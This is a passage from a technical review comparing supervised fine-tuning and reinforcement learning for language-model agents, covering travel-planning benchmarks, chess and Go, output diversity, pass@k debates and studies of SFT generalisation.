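| SFT, then RL with the graded reward | 96.9 | 87.4 | 66.5 | 62.8 |
| SFT, then RL with the all-or-nothing reward | 91.4 | 78.3 | 64.0 | 60.9 |

After SFT, the model passed 77.1 percent of the individual commonsense checks, but only 33.1 percent of its plans passed all eight. As in other long tasks, much of this gap arises because one failure is enough to fail the whole plan. If the checks were independent, only about 12 percent of plans would pass them all. The actual figure is higher because some plans break several rules while others break none. Wu and colleagues don't report results for each rule, so we can't tell whether the SFT model had more trouble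 with global rules than with local ones.

The all-or-nothing reward worked nearly as well as the graded one for this model. It raised success from 19.7 to 60.9 percent without identifying which rule a failed plan had broken, so comparing complete plans was enough to produce most of the improvement.

RL works only when some attempts succeed, so the difficulty of the requests also matters. Wu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of requests, using a reward that first gave partial credit and later required complete success. The model reached 25.9 percent success when trained only on hard requests, which combine several requirements, and 49.9 percent when trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests.

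### What the comparison leaves open

Every RL run started from an SFT model, so the results don't compare SFT and RL as alternatives. Before SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded about once in a thousand attempts, so a group of eight attempts would have contained a complete success less than 1 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept the SFT stage small so that it would teach the format of the task without narrowing the range of plans the model would try during RL.

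The amount of training differed greatly too. SFT of the 7-billion-parameter model made four passes over the 1,198 demonstrations, or about 4,800 examples. RL made five passes over 1,000 requests with eight attempts each, or about 40,000 new trajectories. A larger SFT run or repeated SFT on the model's own successes might have closed some of the gap, but the study tested neither.

The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, was also unreliable. It succeeded on 21.1 percent of TravelPlanner's validation requests, so the student's 19.7 percent on the test set was already close to the teacher's level. Filtering removed the teacher's failures from the data but couldn't improve the teacher's method. It also skewed the data towards easy requests. Wu and colleagues wrote requests with a balanced mix of difficulty levels, but 52 percent of the demonstrations left after filtering were for easy requests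 and only 17 percent were for hard ones.

RL's advantage did not consistently carry over to other tasks. On seven sets of factual questions that the models answered with a search tool, the 7-billion-parameter SFT model averaged 41.9 percent. The RL models averaged between 36.7 and 42.9 percent, and the RL model that made the best travel plans scored lowest. But RL raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on these questions from 11.5 percent to between 16.9 and 25.6 percent, depending on the reward.

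### Answering more questions than the demonstrations contain

*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT and RL on a different kind of long task. An agent received several unrelated questions in one prompt and had to search for the answers and return them in a single list. After each search, the agent wrote a new summary of what it knew and the software deleted the older text, so each summary had to include every answer found so far and every question still open.

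The score is the number of answers that exactly match the reference, so the highest possible score equals the number of questions.

| Questions in the prompt | Score after SFT | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 0.709 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.976 |
| 4 | 0.626 | 1.120 |
| 6 | 0.088 | 1.630 |
| 8 | 0.027 | 1.870 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 1.900 |

The SFT model learned from GPT-4o's trajectories on prompts with one, two or three questions. The RL model started from the base model, without SFT, and trained only on prompts with two questions. Although the SFT model had trained on a wider range of prompt lengths, its score collapsed at six questions, while the RL model's kept rising. The RL model also became less reliable as prompts grew. It answered 41 percent of questions correctly when prompts had one question, 23 percent when they had eight and 12 percent when they had sixteen.

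The collapse may reflect a learned habit of writing short lists more than a general loss of ability. The SFT model had never seen a demonstration with more than three answers. An answer list of the wrong length scores zero, so a model that stopped after three correct answers out of eight would get nothing. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many answers the SFT model gave.

The turn limit also changed at the point where the scores fell. Agents had at most 6 turns for prompts with up to four questions and 20 for prompts with more, and a message after each search showed how many turns remained. A model trained on short trajectories may have responded badly to the unfamiliar numbers, although the RL model had also trained on short tasks and handled them.

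The same work also shows that RL doesn't guarantee success on longer prompts. Search-R1, an agent that other researchers had trained by RL on single questions, scored only 0.064 on prompts with eight questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-following model of the same size, scored 0.87 without any training on the task. This fits the earlier finding that practising skills separately is usually not enough.

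### Where the plans of stronger agents fail

Global constraints also cause trouble for much larger models that have had both SFT and RL. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, DeepPlanning, agents plan trips minute by minute or fill a shopping cart, and each task has exactly one best solution. In the travel tasks, activities must not overlap, the traveller must have time to get from one place to the next, and the total cost must stay within budget. In the shopping tasks, the cheapest cart may contain a more expensive item that makes a coupon usable.

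Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5. Global failures were the most common kind, with 101 in the travel tasks and 52 in the shopping tasks. One run could contain several kinds of error. Agents also overlooked local facts that the user hadn't mentioned, such as a flight with two seats left for a party of four.

Scores on travel planning fell as trips grew from two days to seven. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to small mistakes that spread through the rest of the itinerary, though longer trips also have more places where ordinary errors can occur.

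Alibaba's Qwen team, which created the benchmark, maintains a leaderboard (Qwen, 2026) that shows how differently models can score on single checks and on complete plans. The commonsense score below is the average share of eight areas, such as timing and cost, in which a plan passes every check. The figures are percentages for the travel tasks.

| Model | Commonsense score | Plans meeting all the user's requests | Fully correct plans |
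|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3 | 70.9 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5 | 83.3 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1 | 80.3 | 61.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly below GPT-5.2 on both partial measures but produced far more fully correct plans, so its errors must have been concentrated in fewer plans. A model can therefore pass slightly more checks on average and still produce far fewer usable plans. These models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The rise from 22.7 to 61.5 percent between two successive Claude models suggests that failures on global constraints are not a fixed limit of language models.

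Some requests have no solution, and a good agent should recognise this. *TREK* (2026) tests travel-planning agents on 800 tasks, 267 of them provably impossible because of the route, the budget or the lack of a suitable place. A reference solution gets full marks on all 800, so a model's failures can't come from faulty tasks.

An agent may also discover partway through a task that an earlier choice has made the request impossible to meet. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an RL-trained model had to find private rooms that allowed parties in two Michigan cities. It chose a city, found no suitable room there, then booked an unsuitable one and finished the plan instead of trying another city. The RL-trained models could make local corrections, such as searching for flights when no road route was available, but this problem required changing a decision made several steps earlier.

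### Checking the constraint during the task

One remedy is to check global constraints at every step. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) divides the planning of a trip among several copies of one model. A coordinator assigns a city and a suggested budget to each day, and separate planners work on the days in parallel. Ordinary software keeps a shared record of the money spent and the places booked. If a planner proposes a booking that would exceed the total budget or repeat a venue, the software rejects it and reports the reason, so the planner can correct that booking immediately.

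Bui and colleagues compared this system with an agent that plans the days one after another. Both used Qwen3-8B and were trained with RL on the same 45 requests. The table shows the percentage of five-day trips that stayed within budget on each day.

| Day | Planning in sequence | Planning in parallel with a shared record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 99 |
| 3 | 76 | 95 |
| 5 | 42 | 91 |

Bui and colleagues attribute the decline to "constraint drift", in which the model attends less to the original budget as search results and reasoning accumulate. That may explain part of the decline, but if the measure counts all spending so far, some decline is almost inevitable, since few plans can use up a five-day budget on the first day. The sequential agent had also been trained with RL, so the problem is not specific to SFT.

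On TravelPlanner's test set, the parallel system met every constraint in 52.7 percent of plans, compared with 44.0 percent for the sequential agent. Removing the shared record lowered the parallel system's success on the validation set from 52.8 to 43.2 percent and made repeated venues about four times as common.

Budgets remained the largest source of failure even with the record in place. Bui and colleagues state at one point that budget violations account for 45 percent of failures, but their two detailed breakdowns give 34 and 32 percent. In the sample they read by hand, 62 percent of the budget failures came from spending too much on the first two days, and the rest came from small errors that added up. Software can block a hotel that costs too much, but if no cheaper hotel exists, the earlier plan has to change. The system lets a planner report that its day is impossible, and the coordinator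 can then choose another city. Without this option, the success rate fell by about four percentage points.

RL can also teach a model to manage a budget itself if the reward depends on the budget. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents to complete tasks within a limited number of steps, tool calls or tokens. The agents read their total and remaining budget at every turn. Agents rewarded only for task success still often exceeded their budgets. When the reward also accounted for exceeding the budget, agents generally succeeded within budget more often, including with budgets not seen in training.

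The agents also learned to plan around the step limit. In one comparison, agents limited to 10 steps made about 1.9 tool calls per step, while those limited to 32 steps made about 1.5 to 1.6.

Lamb and colleagues also compared two simple ways to enforce the limit during training. One stopped each attempt when its budget ran out, and the other let the attempt continue but gave it a reward of zero if it exceeded its budget. Letting attempts continue worked better. Averaged over all budgets and settings, its success rate was 3.3 percentage points below the best method's, compared with 7.6 points for stopping early. They suggest that a model learns from the low score of a complete attempt that goes over budget. They did not compare these methods with SFT, and their budgets limited computation rather than money.

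## Finding solutions that no demonstration contains

A model can learn from demonstrations how to plan a trip within a budget because people already know how to do it, but nobody can demonstrate the solution to an open problem in mathematics. A model that imitates people can sometimes outperform all of them, but the known ways of achieving this mostly rely on knowledge the demonstrators already had.

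### Beating the players in the training data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess. The training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the rules or a picture of the board. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, while the model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

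The two models beat their demonstrators only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature τ, the software raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, and at temperatures near zero the software almost always picks the most likely token.

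Suppose a chess position has one good move and six bad ones. Many weak players face it, and each finds the good move 40 percent of the time and otherwise picks a bad move at random. A model that fits their games exactly assigns a probability of 40 percent to the good move and 10 percent to each bad one. In a second position, the players also find the good move 40 percent of the time, but otherwise they all make the same bad move. The table shows how often the model plays the good move.

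| Temperature | Mistakes spread over six moves | Everyone makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote among the players. It filters out mistakes that differ from player to player, but not a mistake that most of them share. At temperature 1 there is no vote, and the model's expected score is the average of the players' scores. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can't beat the best player at this temperature, assuming that every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position.

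To see where the improvement came from, they used the chess program Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this estimate by an average of 2.15 percentage points. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions, as we would expect if weak players lose through occasional blunders and make them in different positions.

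The model with a cap of 1500 may have failed because its demonstrators were too alike. In common positions, players in its dataset chose from a narrower range of moves than players in the other two datasets did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. They also caution that a model's ability to cancel out errors isn't evidence that it can find solutions beyond those of human experts. A good move can win the vote only if enough players already choose it.

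### Denoising, selection and generalisation

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect skill denoising and describe two others, skill selection and skill generalisation. They tested all three with simulated writers who produced text about fictional people and places, so that the models couldn't have learned the facts in pretraining.

In the denoising test, each writer knew 20 percent of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A model that learned from 100 such writers answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly.

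Skill selection can work even when most people share a misconception, as long as those people rarely write about the subject. If lawyers write most of the text about law, a model that reproduces the most common legal answer is mostly copying lawyers. In the experiment, models became almost perfectly accurate even when each writer knew only 1 percent of the facts, if there were enough writers and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

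In skill generalisation, a model combines facts that no single writer knows together. Suppose one writer knows who composed an opera and another knows where that composer was born. Neither could name the birthplace of the opera's composer, but a model trained on text from both might. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule, although it reproduced the individual facts almost perfectly. When the model could write down the intermediate fact first, its accuracy rose above 60 percent.

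An imitator can therefore have more knowledge and make fewer mistakes than any one of its demonstrators. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out skill discovery, in which a model learns to do something none of its sources could.

### Predicting human moves and winning at Go

The board game Go is a clear case of discovery. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained two neural networks with the same architecture for *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). One learned to predict the moves of strong human players, while the other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random play and learned only from games against itself. Both chose moves by searching through possible continuations.

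The network that learned from human games predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training and became much stronger. As in the example with four correct answers, accuracy at imitation was a poor guide to success at the task.

AlphaGo Zero's training also included a form of imitation. After each search, the network learned to predict the moves that the search had favoured. These moves served as demonstrations, and they were usually slightly better than the ones the network could choose alone. As the network improved, so did the search, and eventually the demonstrations were better than any human game. Ordinary SFT is therefore limited partly by its fixed data, not only by its loss.

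Go suits this method unusually well. A program can check the rules and the result exactly, and every game has a winner, so even a weak player gets a useful signal. But a language model working on a very hard problem may fail every attempt, in which case it learns nothing from GRPO.

### Why next-token training encourages copying

Some creative tasks require planning that the finished text doesn't show. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a joke that asks what shoes spies wear and answers "sneakers". The answer comes last, but the writer needs to think of it before choosing "shoes" and "spies".

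The task uses families of symbols, each with one parent and many children. Every training example lists two children followed by their parent. The model never sees a complete list of the families, and it has to generate new valid examples from what it has memorised.

The natural method is to choose a parent first and then pick two of its children. But in next-token training, the model sees both children before it has to predict the parent, so it can look up the parent they share. Training then no longer pushes the model to choose a parent before writing the first child. Instead, the model has to predict the second child from the first, which means learning which children occur together.

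With 10 families of 100 children, there are 1,000 links between parents and children but 99,000 ordered pairs of siblings. A model that plans the parent needs to learn only the links, while a model that predicts each child from the previous one has far more to learn. With limited data, the second model tends to repeat the examples it has seen.

Nagarajan and colleagues compared next-token training with two alternatives on this and three similar tasks. The first was teacherless training, which they combined with the ordinary next-token loss. It hides the reference answer and trains the model to predict all the answer's tokens at once from the prompt, so the model can't use the children to predict the parent. The second was a diffusion model, which starts with every position masked and fills in the text over several steps. They scored each method by the share of its outputs that were valid,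 distinct from each other and absent from the training data.

Adding teacherless training raised the score of a model with 2 billion parameters on all four tasks. On the two that required recalling links from memory, the score rose by a factor of nearly five. Teacherless training helped small models much less, and sometimes not at all. A small diffusion model scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. When the next-token models failed, it was usually because they copied a training example.

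Adding randomness at the start of the input also helped. Nagarajan and colleagues put a meaningless random string before each training example and gave the model a new string each time it generated an answer. The outputs then varied even when the software always picked the most likely token. This may be because the string lets the model settle on one plan at the start, but the researchers don't yet understand the effect.

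These results show that next-token training uses data inefficiently on such tasks, and the gap should shrink with more data. The tasks test only new examples of a familiar pattern, which is much easier than inventing a new method. The experiments did not include RL or written reasoning, and a model that wrote down the parent before starting its answer could avoid the problem. On a more realistic task, summarising news articles, teacherless training made the larger models' outputs only slightly more varied.

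### How SFT reduces variety

A low temperature suits a model that gets one attempt. A search over many attempts needs variety, and SFT tends to reduce it.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can reduce the diversity of a model's outputs, using an example of four tokens with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the third is the reference token, the SFT loss pushes its score up with a strength of 0.8 and pushes the others down with strengths of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The most likely alternatives are therefore pushed down the most, even when they are valid. The pressure stops only when the reference token has a probability of 1.

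*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared six models before and after SFT on Alpaca. It scored how much wording a model's answers to the same prompt shared, on a scale from 0 to 100. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the overlap rose from 11.4 to 22.5 on short stories and from 12.7 to 44.5 on other short writing tasks. Overlap also rose for the other models, except that Qwen-3-8B's stories became slightly more varied. Quality ratings from a language model rose too, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing.

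Losing good alternatives makes later search harder. Suppose a problem requires an unusual method that a model tries 5 percent of the time. The model has a 56 percent chance of trying it at least once in 16 attempts. If SFT on more conventional solutions lowers the rate to 0.5 percent, that chance falls to 8 percent.

Li and colleagues developed a loss called GEM to preserve variety. It is equivalent to applying the usual loss to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, like those at a low temperature. The sharpened copy can fit the reference answer closely while the model itself keeps more probability on alternatives. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with each loss on the same data.

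| Measure | Usual loss | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, a measure of variety | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Coding problems solved in one attempt | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| Coding problems solved at least once in 100 attempts | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Average drop on six general tests | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

The two models did equally well in a single attempt, but GEM's extra variety let the search solve more problems. In chat, where a scoring model picked the best of 32 answers, GEM raised the win rate against GPT-4 by 3.1 percentage points.

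The same thing happened in mathematics. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* modifies GEM to give more weight to poorly predicted tokens. On the Minerva benchmark, this loss raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once from 30.9 to 38.6 percent, although the model's average success rate per attempt fell from 15.1 to 14.7 percent. The paper does not test whether the added variety also improves later RL.

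### Whether RL goes beyond the base model

RL can reward a solution that nobody demonstrated, but the model has to produce it first. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that RL with verifiable rewards mostly makes models more reliable at what they could already do. They used pass@k to compare models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

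The RL models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

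An example with two problems shows how both can happen. The success rates per attempt are invented.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt on problem A | 60% | 95% |
| Success per attempt on problem B | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 31% | 48% |
| Average pass@128 | 96% | 56% |

After RL, the model solves problem A much more reliably but almost never solves problem B. A user who wants one answer should prefer the RL model, while someone who can sample many answers and check them reliably should prefer the base model.

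A base model could reach correct final answers by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. On 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. On two competition problems, the base model also gave high probability to the RL model's answers. This suggests that RL had selected kinds of reasoning the base model could already produce, though two problems are a small sample.

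SFT did better on this test. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained with SFT on reasoning from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts shown. SFT can extend what a model can do when a better teacher exists, though here, as with MintAct, much of the teacher's ability came from RL.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A language model gives some probability to almost every possible text, so the base model could in principle write any solution the RL model writes. But if RL raises a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in two, the model has in practice gained an ability. Experiments can only measure whether a solution appears within a chosen number of attempts.

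### Problems that need a different strategy

*OMEGA* tested whether RL on one kind of problem helps a model find a different strategy for another kind. In one pair of tasks, the training problems involve counting the five-letter words that can be made from three Cs, two As and two Ts, and working through the cases is a good method. The test problems involve counting the words of length n when each of three letters is available n − 1 times. Counting all 3ⁿ words and subtracting the three that repeat a single letter n times is much easier here, and gives 59,046 for n = 10.

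After RL on about 1,000 problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became better at problems that suited the familiar method. On problems that needed a new method, its accuracy stayed near zero in most of the seven settings. The only clear gain was 10 percentage points, and it came from easy cases where the familiar method still worked. In a task about matrices, accuracy on the test problems fell from 70 percent before RL to 40 percent after it.

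This is good evidence that practising one strategy doesn't lead a model to invent another, and can even make that harder. It is weaker evidence about what RL can discover, because the training problems never rewarded the new strategy. A fairer test would be to run RL on problems where the familiar method fails and a better one earns a reward.

### Evidence that RL can make new problems solvable

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that RL can expand a model's abilities if it runs long enough. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They used several techniques to keep its attempts varied, such as periodically resetting the reference model that limits how far the trained model can drift.

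Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom helped develop ProRL, tested the resulting models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave each model and its starting model the same number of attempts, often thousands, and recorded which questions each solved at least once. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had. Both solved another 2,388.

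Of the 48 gains, 39 were on tasks outside mathematics. On a few puzzles, an earlier version of ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model at every number of attempts tested. On one set of graph-colouring problems, ProRL was right 96 percent of the time in a single attempt and the starting model 12 percent, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28 percent in a single attempt and the starting model 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent.

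Losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one, which chance can't easily explain. All eight comparisons of RL models with their starting models showed a net loss, though some of these losses were very small. Chance can account for some individual gains and losses, since a model may produce a rare solution in one set of attempts and miss it in another.

Wu and colleagues also trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT and another with DAPO, an RL method based on GRPO, using the same dataset. On Minerva, the RL model solved 40.8 percent of problems in one attempt and the SFT model solved 36.0 percent. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 66.9 percent and the RL model 55.2 percent. SFT matched or exceeded the base model's coverage on all six benchmarks, while RL reduced it on four. SFT therefore doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Its effect depends on whether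 the demonstrations teach the model useful methods or make it less likely to use those it already has.

The total number of problems a model can solve can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that RL made a noticeable share of them solvable. As training continued, the model lost the ability to solve more and more other problems, which offset the gains. However, failing all 256 attempts doesn't prove that the base model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.3 percent chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 about 46 percent of the time.

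The comparison must also give both models the same chance to reason. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), RL seemed to make many more problems solvable when the prompt format suppressed reasoning. When the starting model could also reason, its results over many attempts were close to the RL model's. RL still raised single-attempt accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and shortened the answers by a quarter.

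Tasks with tools may offer more room for discovery, because tools can give an agent information it could not produce by trying again on its own. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using a search tool. SFT and RL used the same 200 questions. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

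| Problems | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Questions that need two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Questions whose second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The third group includes questions such as what nationality a film's director is, where the agent must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. On these questions, RL gained five problems and lost one, while SFT lost more than it gained. The improvement came mainly from how the RL model used the information it found, and less from what it searched for.

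A net gain of four problems could easily be due to chance. The difference between RL and SFT is more convincing, because RL solved nine problems that SFT missed, while SFT solved only one that RL missed. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to RL's exploration. But the demonstrations were assembled from the dataset's notes on which facts support each answer, and may have been poor examples of searching. RL also trained on about 16,000 attempts, while SFT trained on 200 demonstrations.

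The choice of training problems may also matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can exceed the base model when a curriculum guides the order of training. A suitable order could let a model use each newly learned skill to solve harder problems. Another option is to supply demonstrations for problems that RL can't solve alone. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes the dispute as unresolved and suggests that RL sharpens skills a model already has but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. This view fits most of the results, including the studies in which RL taught models to combine skills they already had.

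### New constructions in mathematics

AI systems have since found solutions that no demonstration contained. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

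The proof shows that an AI system can go beyond its demonstrations. OpenAI has said since 2024 that it trains its reasoning models with large-scale RL, but the proof doesn't show how much the result owed to that training, to knowledge from pretraining, or to a long search while the system worked on the problem. Separating these contributions would require running the same system with and without RL, and outside researchers can't do that because the model is closed and they don't have its earlier versions.

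## Does supervised fine-tuning memorise or generalise?

Users need a model to cope when a familiar task changes slightly, even if most never need it to solve an open problem. Researchers disagree about whether SFT can teach this. The best-known case against it is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025). In their terms, a model memorises if it reproduces near-exact copies of its training answers, and it generalises if it learns rules that carry over to new versions of the task. Later studies changed the demonstrations, the length of training or the amount of data, and got much better results from SFT.

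### The same task under a new rule

Chu and colleagues used two tasks. In a card game, the model sees four playing cards and writes a formula that equals 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contained at least one of them. In a navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", but in the test it could turn using only "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". The prompt always stated the current rule.

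Llama-3.2-Vision-11B first learned the output format through SFT. One copy then continued with SFT and another with RL, using equal compute. The table shows results under the new rules. Card scores are the percentage of hands solved, and navigation scores are the percentage of single steps that match the expert's.

| Task | Starting point | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
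| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The fall from 80.8 to 1.3 percent is striking because a model that picked at random among the six permitted actions (four turns, going forward and stopping) would be right about 17 percent of the time. The SFT model was therefore probably giving many answers that the new rule didn't allow. This fits one failure in the paper, where the directions said to turn right to face northwest and an over-trained model answered "northwest" instead of the permitted action, "right".

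RL also did better when the pictures changed but the rules stayed the same. Both models started out solving 23.6 percent of hands with red cards. After training on black cards, the SFT model solved 13.7 percent of them and the RL model 41.2 percent.

In text navigation, RL gained much less under the new rules than SFT lost. Both methods also look better when scored on single steps than on whole routes. In navigation with images, neither completed more than 1 percent of whole routes. RL also needed an initial round of SFT, without which the model wrote rambling answers that earned no useful reward. But if the model had already had far too much SFT, RL could not repair the damage.

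The RL runs let the model revise a wrong answer after feedback, while the SFT data consisted of single correct answers. For the same compute, RL improved the score under the new card rule by 5.99 percentage points with ten attempts per hand, but by only 0.48 points with one. Some of RL's advantage on the cards therefore came from repeated attempts.

Chu and colleagues tested whether better data would help SFT by adding failed attempts and feedback to the card demonstrations. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself. But the demonstrations all used the original rule, so the model still never saw a face card count as anything but 10.

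Similar results have come from less artificial tasks. In *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), RL consistently beat SFT at translating legal texts. The same paper cites a study of medical multiple-choice questions in which RL was 8 points more accurate than SFT on unfamiliar data.

### The right move in the wrong words

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right". In the test prompts, these moves had different names, such as the numbers 1 to 4. After SFT on answers alone, Qwen solved 98 percent of the puzzles with the original move names and none with the new names.

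The model might have lost the ability to play, or it might have produced the right moves under their old names. To separate these explanations, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" test, in which the prompt specified numbers but the software accepted only the original words. Qwen solved 93 percent of these puzzles, so it could still play but was not following the part of the prompt that named the moves.

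That part had been identical in every training example, so a model could reach a low loss without using it. Lin and colleagues therefore varied it. Each new Sokoban example replaced the four moves with random words and explained what each word meant. In the card game, the value of the face cards changed from example to example. They also tried demonstrations that included written reasoning instead of only the answer. The table gives Qwen's success rates in percent.

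| Training | Sokoban, original | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, faces count as 5 | Cards, faces count as 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 23 | 6 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 93 | 89 |
| RL | 90 | 69 | 10 | 80 | 80 |

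Varied prompts restored the ability to follow new instructions, without any change to the loss. But they did not make the model better at harder puzzles, and they hardly helped with the rule that Chu and colleagues had used. That rule requires the model to read a new instruction and also calculate with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training. Written reasoning raised success on this rule from 6 to 86 percent. The original card result therefore had less to do with memorised instructions than the navigation result did.

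The comparison with RL is less reliable. At least one RL run was weak, since Llama scored only 43 percent on the original Sokoban puzzles. Lin and colleagues also chose each model's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests they report. They took the written reasoning for SFT from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on each task, and kept only its correct answers, so SFT passed on a way of solving these puzzles that RL had already improved.

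### Training for longer

Written reasoning can also help with subjects that the demonstrations don't cover, but a short training run may hide this. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with a long solution by Qwen3-32B that reached the correct answer. After one pass over the data, the model was much better at mathematics, but it had improved little on some tests of coding and science and was worse at following instructions. Earlier researchers had stopped at about this point and concluded that SFT doesn't transfer.

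Ren and colleagues continued training for eight passes. Scores on several of the other subjects dipped, recovered, and then rose above where they had started. During the dip, the model's answers became very long and kept returning to unproductive ideas. Later answers were shorter and more often right. This suggests that the model learned to imitate the surface form of long reasoning before it learned to use such reasoning.

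With the number of updates and the batch size fixed, eight passes over 2,500 examples worked better than one pass over 20,000. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 59.9 percent with eight passes and 46.8 percent with one. Doubling the learning rate, keeping it constant and making 16 passes was too much training, and scores fell on most tests, including mathematics.

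The choice of demonstrations mattered at least as much. The next table shows percentage scores for the same 14-billion-parameter model trained on different sets of about 20,000 examples each. AIME24 is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Demonstrations | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
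| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Same solutions, final write-up only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Short human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
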